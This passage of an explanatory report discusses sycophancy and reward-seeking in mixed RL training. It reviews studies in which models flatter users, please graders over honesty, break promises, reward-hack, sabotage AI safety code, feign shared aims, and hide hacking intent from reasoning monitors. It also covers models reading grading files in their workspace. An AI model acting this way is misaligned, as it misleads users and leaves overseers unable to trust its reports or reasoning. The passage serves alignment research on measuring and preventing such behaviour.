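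Swapping the labels teaches the policy to imitate the weaker model, so it isn't a practical remedy, but it does show that a difference between the two source models can pass sycophancy to the policy through ordinary replies. Filtering out up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs had little effect, and *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) likewise reports only a slight reduction after removing 30,000. Choosing less sycophantic models to write the preferred replies looks more promising. Across 15 pairs of models, the ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

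A developer can also add counter-examples, in which the preferred reply corrects the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend balancing the data so that the preferred reply agrees with users when they are right and corrects them when they are wrong, but they did not train a model on such data. These experiments on preference data used DPO or only analysed the labels, so the effect on a reward model in a mixed run is still unknown.

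### Penalising agreement in the reward

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a prompt is

$$\lambda^* = \max\Big(0,\;\beta\log\frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}\Big)$$

With a constant bonus of 0.05, the penalty is also 0.05. In the example with smooth and crude agreement, the penalty is 0.19 at β = 0.1, even though agreement scored lower on average. They prove that this correction changes the optimal policy as little as possible, measured by KL divergence, but they did not train a model with it.

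Group normalisation makes the size of the penalty hard to set. If the penalty is 0.10 and the bonus 0.05, the four bakery scores become 0.95, 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00. The advantages reverse to −1, −1, +1 and +1, so an overcorrection of only 0.05 pushes the policy towards disagreement as strongly as a large one would. This is acceptable if the user is wrong, but on other prompts it would train the policy to be contrary. The method must therefore reliably detect both whether the claim is false and whether the reply endorses it. The policy may also learn to agree in ways the detector misses, for example by leaving out an objection.

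A simpler approach is to change the reward model's input. Sharma and colleagues placed a request for truthful answers before each conversation, and the Claude 2 reward model then selected less sycophantic replies. On the hardest misconceptions, when choosing the best of 4,096 replies from a deliberately sycophantic model, the ordinary reward model picked a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal scorer that always preferred the truth.

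### Making resistance checkable

In a mixed run, the developer can also put mistaken users into the checkable prompts. The train question could end with "I think it's 4 hours", and the checker would still accept only 3 hours. In a two-turn version, the user objects after the policy has answered correctly, and the checker scores the second answer. The developer would also need to include users who are right, because otherwise the policy could earn the reward by always contradicting the user.

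Blank and colleagues' test has 1,000 factual questions and 11 ways of challenging a correct answer, so a developer could train on some of the challenges and keep the others for testing. The policy must sometimes resist to have something to learn from. If it gives way 99% of the time, every response will give way in about 85% of groups of 16. Training could begin with mild objections and move on to stronger ones as the policy improves.

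A model that becomes less sycophantic on factual questions may not become less sycophantic when giving advice. Yang and colleagues measured a third model, SmolLM3, after training on example answers and again at release. The rate at which it abandoned correct answers fell from 53.4% to 42.6%, but its agreement with users' opinions stayed near 92%. Even if the policy learns to correct the would-be baker's arithmetic, its reward for praising the plan still depends on the reward model.

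## Tests of whether training teaches models to please their graders

Praising the bakery plan earns a high score from one particular reward model. A policy could also learn the more general strategy of working out how each response will be scored and writing whatever scores well. Checkers and reward models reward different things, but this strategy works on every prompt in a mixed run because every prompt has a scorer. It leads to the same answer as an honest attempt on the train question, "3 hours", but may lead to flattery on the bakery question.

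Researchers call this tendency reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model represents its grader, the process that scores it, and adjusts its behaviour to what it predicts the grader will reward. Reward hacking is a narrower idea and doesn't require the model to represent a grader. A model can hack out of habit, for instance by always marking difficult tests to be skipped. A reward-seeking model may behave well as long as its grader rewards good behaviour. During training it then looks exactly like a model that follows its developer's intentions, and the two behave differently only when the grader is wrong or absent.

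### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows signs of reward-seeking. In one test, a late training checkpoint of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, had to produce a random odd number. Stray metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model returned 4. But a model can act on a belief without writing it down. A capable model that reads about a grader in its prompt may also recognise that it is being tested and adjust its behaviour.

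Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, got around this by changing the model's beliefs through training. The study was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The researchers generated thousands of articles, memos and transcripts describing a fictional world in which graders reward one coding style, and trained a copy of the model to predict this text. The documents described what graders reward but not how AI models behave, so that the model could not simply imitate an example.

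Teaching a model one belief at a time turned out not to be enough to test whether it was trying to please its grader. If a model learns that graders like list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and starts writing them, it may be pleasing the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues saw this kind of inference in early trials. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that comprehensions were preferred under European law, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and began using them.

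The final design therefore sets the grader against an opposing authority. In one copy of the model, the documents give the grader a preference for feature f and the other authority a preference for its opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. If R₁ and R₂ are the rates at which the two copies produce f, the measure is

$$\Delta_f = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

Each copy of the model trained on about 20 million tokens of documents. The features were comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors, chosen because neither option is better. The authorities opposing the grader were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law. The results are in log-odds so that features with different starting rates can be compared, and a positive value means that the model follows the grader.

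To validate the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified the favoured authority each time. They also applied it to a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. The gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, adds that the gap shifted much less for a weaker reward-hacking version of another model, Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's view of how thoroughly each model had learned to hack.

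### The trend during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then tested several checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run for o3 that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gap stayed small and changed comparatively little. The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others.

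Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish its task. One copy had learned that graders reward finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise and the log-odds gap, calculated from the rounded rates.

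| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents did not cause that dishonesty. Believing that graders reward honesty cut the rate to 9%. The early checkpoint became more honest under both beliefs, probably because both sets of documents discuss honesty at length, as Højmark and colleagues suspect. It is worrying that the late checkpoint's honesty depends on what it believes about graders, because if it keeps promises only when it thinks promise-keeping is scored, there is little reason to expect it to keep them where nothing is scored. A second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator,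 showed the same pattern.

Part of the trend could have other explanations. Later checkpoints may be better at applying what they learned from the documents, which would enlarge any slight preference for the grader but leave a gap near zero unchanged, so the flat control comparisons do not rule this out. The measure also depends on the model recalling the documents while it works, and recall was low in some environments. Højmark and colleagues tried to match the documents for length, variety and tone, but acknowledge that an unnoticed difference could favour one authority.

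The main limitation of these tests for a mixed run is that they covered only coding and agentic tasks, and the grader in the documents was an automatic code grader. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to vary with context, so a model trained on human feedback might be most sensitive to what is rewarded in conversation, and one trained with checkers to what is rewarded in code. A mixed run could produce both sensitivities or a single general one. Applying the same method to chat, with documents about what a reward model prefers, would help distinguish these possibilities.

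### A replication on Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, using versions its developers released from before and after its final stage of reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. vigji did the work during a course on AI safety and published the code, the documents and every test output.

The two results are compatible. Olmo 3 had already learned from example answers and preference pairs before its final stage, whereas the o3 checkpoints had no safety training. Preference training may make a model less likely to favour a grader over users. The amount of reinforcement learning could also matter. Even in o3, the effect on honesty was small at the early checkpoint, so a shorter or less intensive run might never produce a large effect.

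A third possibility is that the method works less well on Olmo. The method uses documents to attach a preference to the model's concept of a grader, so the model must already have a fairly clear concept of one. Højmark and colleagues expect this concept to be sharper in more capable models. Researchers could check this possibility by deliberately training an Olmo model to please graders. If the measure detected the effect, as it did with gpt-oss-120b, the negative result would be much stronger evidence.

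Olmo 3 is especially relevant here because at least one version was trained with both kinds of reward. *OLMo 3 Think*, a set of notes on the reasoning version, reports that its reinforcement learning combined checkable tasks with tasks judged by a language model. Finding no measurable reward-seeking in such a model would be mildly reassuring, since it would mean that mixing rewards doesn't always cause it. Showing what the mixture contributed would still require a matching run that used checkers alone.

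### Whether variety helps or hurts

In theory, more variety in training could favor a general habit of working out what each scorer rewards. That habit can earn reward on every prompt, while a trick that exploits one scorer earns reward only on that scorer's prompts. *Physics of RL* studies this in a mathematical toy model, where enough variety can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability of such reasoning multiplies the variety required by about the same factor.

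A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a run has 1,000 updates, split evenly across its environments. In each environment, a narrow trick that works only there starts with a relative weight of 1 in 100, and guessing what the grader will reward starts at 1 in 10,000. Both earn the same reward, and each update that reinforces a strategy multiplies its weight by 1.01. With one environment, both strategies get all 1,000 updates, and the trick stays 100 times as common. With 100 environments, each trick gets 10 updates and grows by about 10%. Guessing still gets all 1,000, grows about 21,000-fold, and ends up about 190 times as common as any one trick. The calculation generously assumes that what the policy learns about guessing in one environment transfers completely to the others.

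Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) turns such arguments into measurable quantities. Van der Weij and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, call their framework trait selection decomposition. It tracks a trait's rate, or how common a feature of the model's behaviour is, and quantifies the training pressures that raise or lower it. The framework predicts that, with compute held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. The researchers checked the framework on several training pipelines and models. But the prediction concerns variety in environments, and adding a second kind of scorer is only one source of variety. A test for mixed runs would have to keep the prompts the same and change only the scorer.

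The same calculation also supports the opposite view. Spreading the run over 100 environments reduced the growth of each narrow trick from 21,000-fold to 10%, and NVIDIA's claim about simultaneous training relies on this dilution. Doing the task also works in every environment, so it gets all 1,000 updates, just as guessing what the grader wants does. If every scorer were accurate, the two strategies would earn the same reward, and variety would favour neither. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes the related point that reward-seeking is only one of a family of motivations that training could favour about equally, and that none of them is certain to emerge.

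Whether training favours honest work or reward-seeking therefore depends on how much reward the scorers give for the wrong thing. A sound checker gives almost none, but a reward model that scores praise highly gives some on nearly every request for advice. In a mixed run, much of the pressure towards reward-seeking may come from the reward model.

Varied prompts also dilute that pressure less when they share a grader. A run may include dozens of checkable environments, each with its own tests, but one reward model often scores all the chat. A trick that exploits it, such as warm praise, then works on every chat prompt, whatever the topic. If half of the 1,000 updates come from the reward model, the trick gets 500 of them, and its weight grows from 0.01 to 1.4, about two-thirds of the 2.1 reached by the general strategy of guessing what the grader wants. Using several reward models with different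 weaknesses would restore some of the dilution, but it would also give the general strategy more of an advantage over each exploit.

### When hacking on code spreads to other behaviour

Reward hacking can also affect behaviour that no grader scored. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tests, either through synthetic documents or in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's own training, which they chose because a model could cheat on them. One of the hacks ended the test program early with a signal that meant success.

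The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also developed other behaviors that the coding rewards did not target. It began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share its developer's aims. In a test with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the researchers asked the model to help with code for AI safety research, and it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

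MacDiarmid and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, using ordinary chat prompts. The model behaved well in tests that resembled those prompts but continued to misbehave on agentic tasks. In a mixed run, chat training with a reward model can likewise make a policy look trustworthy in conversation while habits it learned from a flawed checker persist in agentic work, where a developer who tests only chat would miss them.

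Three measures did work. One was preventing the model from hacking at all, and another was using more varied prompts in the human-feedback training, including agentic ones. The third, inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this setting. The model still hacks, but it no longer learns to connect hacking with disobedience, and most of the wider misbehaviour disappears. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, doubts that developers can yet be sure why this works. The prompt is supposed to make the model hack because it is following instructions, but it might instead strengthen reward-seeking and tie it to settings that resemble the training environments.

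These experiments deliberately made hacking likely, so they show what hacking can lead to, not how often this happens in an ordinary run. Later work suggests the effect is real but uneven. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reproduced part of it in open models, including a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. Giving information about hacks in the prompt led to the most egregious examples, but some runs with synthetic documents had higher overall rates of misbehaviour. An Olmo model can therefore learn harmful behaviour from reward hacking, which makes it more plausible that vigji's negative result reflects how Olmo 3 was trained rather than a general resistance.

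Good behaviour can also spread beyond the scenarios used in training. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained models with reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that rewarded beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of tests of aligned behaviour, including in domains outside the training, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. Transfer between the parts of a run is therefore useful when the scorers reward what the developer wants, though it is a risk if one of them is easy to fool. The hacks that MacDiarmid and colleagues studied all fooled programming tests, so we can't tell from them whether learning to flatter a reward model spreads as far.

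### What each scorer should see

When a policy reasons about its graders in writing, penalising that reasoning can teach it to hide its shortcuts rather than stop taking them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had already seen the same problem in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, where they deliberately penalised a policy when a monitor found signs of hacking in its reasoning. With enough training, the policy went on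 hacking but hid its intent. They also advise against putting strong training pressure on the reasoning.

A reward model that reads the reasoning can create the same incentive. Suppose the policy writes four replies about the bakery. Two praise the plan, and the reasoning behind one includes the statement that praise will probably score well. The other two ask about rent and list pros and cons. The table compares a reward model that is given only the reply with one that also gets the reasoning and subtracts 1 for that statement.

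| Reply | Score, reply only | Advantage | Score, with reasoning | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise, with the admission | 2.1 | +0.75 | 1.1 | −0.35 |
| Praise, without it | 2.1 | +0.75 | 2.1 | +1.21 |
| Questions about rent | 1.7 | +0.18 | 1.7 | +0.58 |
| List of pros and cons | 0.4 | −1.68 | 0.4 | −1.44 |

The deduction makes flattery that the policy states openly in its reasoning less likely, but it strengthens the push towards flattery that the reasoning doesn't explain. It also favours the questions about rent, so flattery might become somewhat less common overall. The remaining flattery would be harder to detect, and a developer reading the reasoning could mistake it for sincere enthusiasm.

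This is a reason to show a reward model only the final reply, as DeepSeek did with R1's helpfulness model. DeepSeek's safety model also scored the reasoning, so it carried the risk that Google and OpenAI observed. A developer worried about harmful reasoning can score the final reply for safety and have a separate monitor read the reasoning, without using the monitor's output in the reward. For agents, the scorer still needs to see the actions, because an agent can delete someone's files and then write a polite final message.

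A model's written reasoning can be incomplete even when the reward does not score it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Scoring only the answer also shapes the reasoning indirectly, because the update reinforces everything the policy wrote before a high-scoring reply. However, answer-only scoring does not directly reward the policy for hiding its reasons.

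Developers should also limit what the policy can see of its scorers by keeping the router's source labels, the reward model's rubric and the checker's files out of the prompt and workspace unless the task requires them. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, o3 checkpoints looked for or read the grader in up to a third of samples. One checkpoint added irrelevant code because a grading file in its workspace checked for it.

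Removing all knowledge about grading from a model is riskier. Puria would probably remove information about specific training environments and tests, but keep general knowledge of how graders work. Current models tend to meet automatic graders' literal requirements without considering the task's purpose. They may do this less with people because they can tell people from graders. In Puria's scenario, a model that can no longer tell them apart still follows instructions literally, and now does so with people too.
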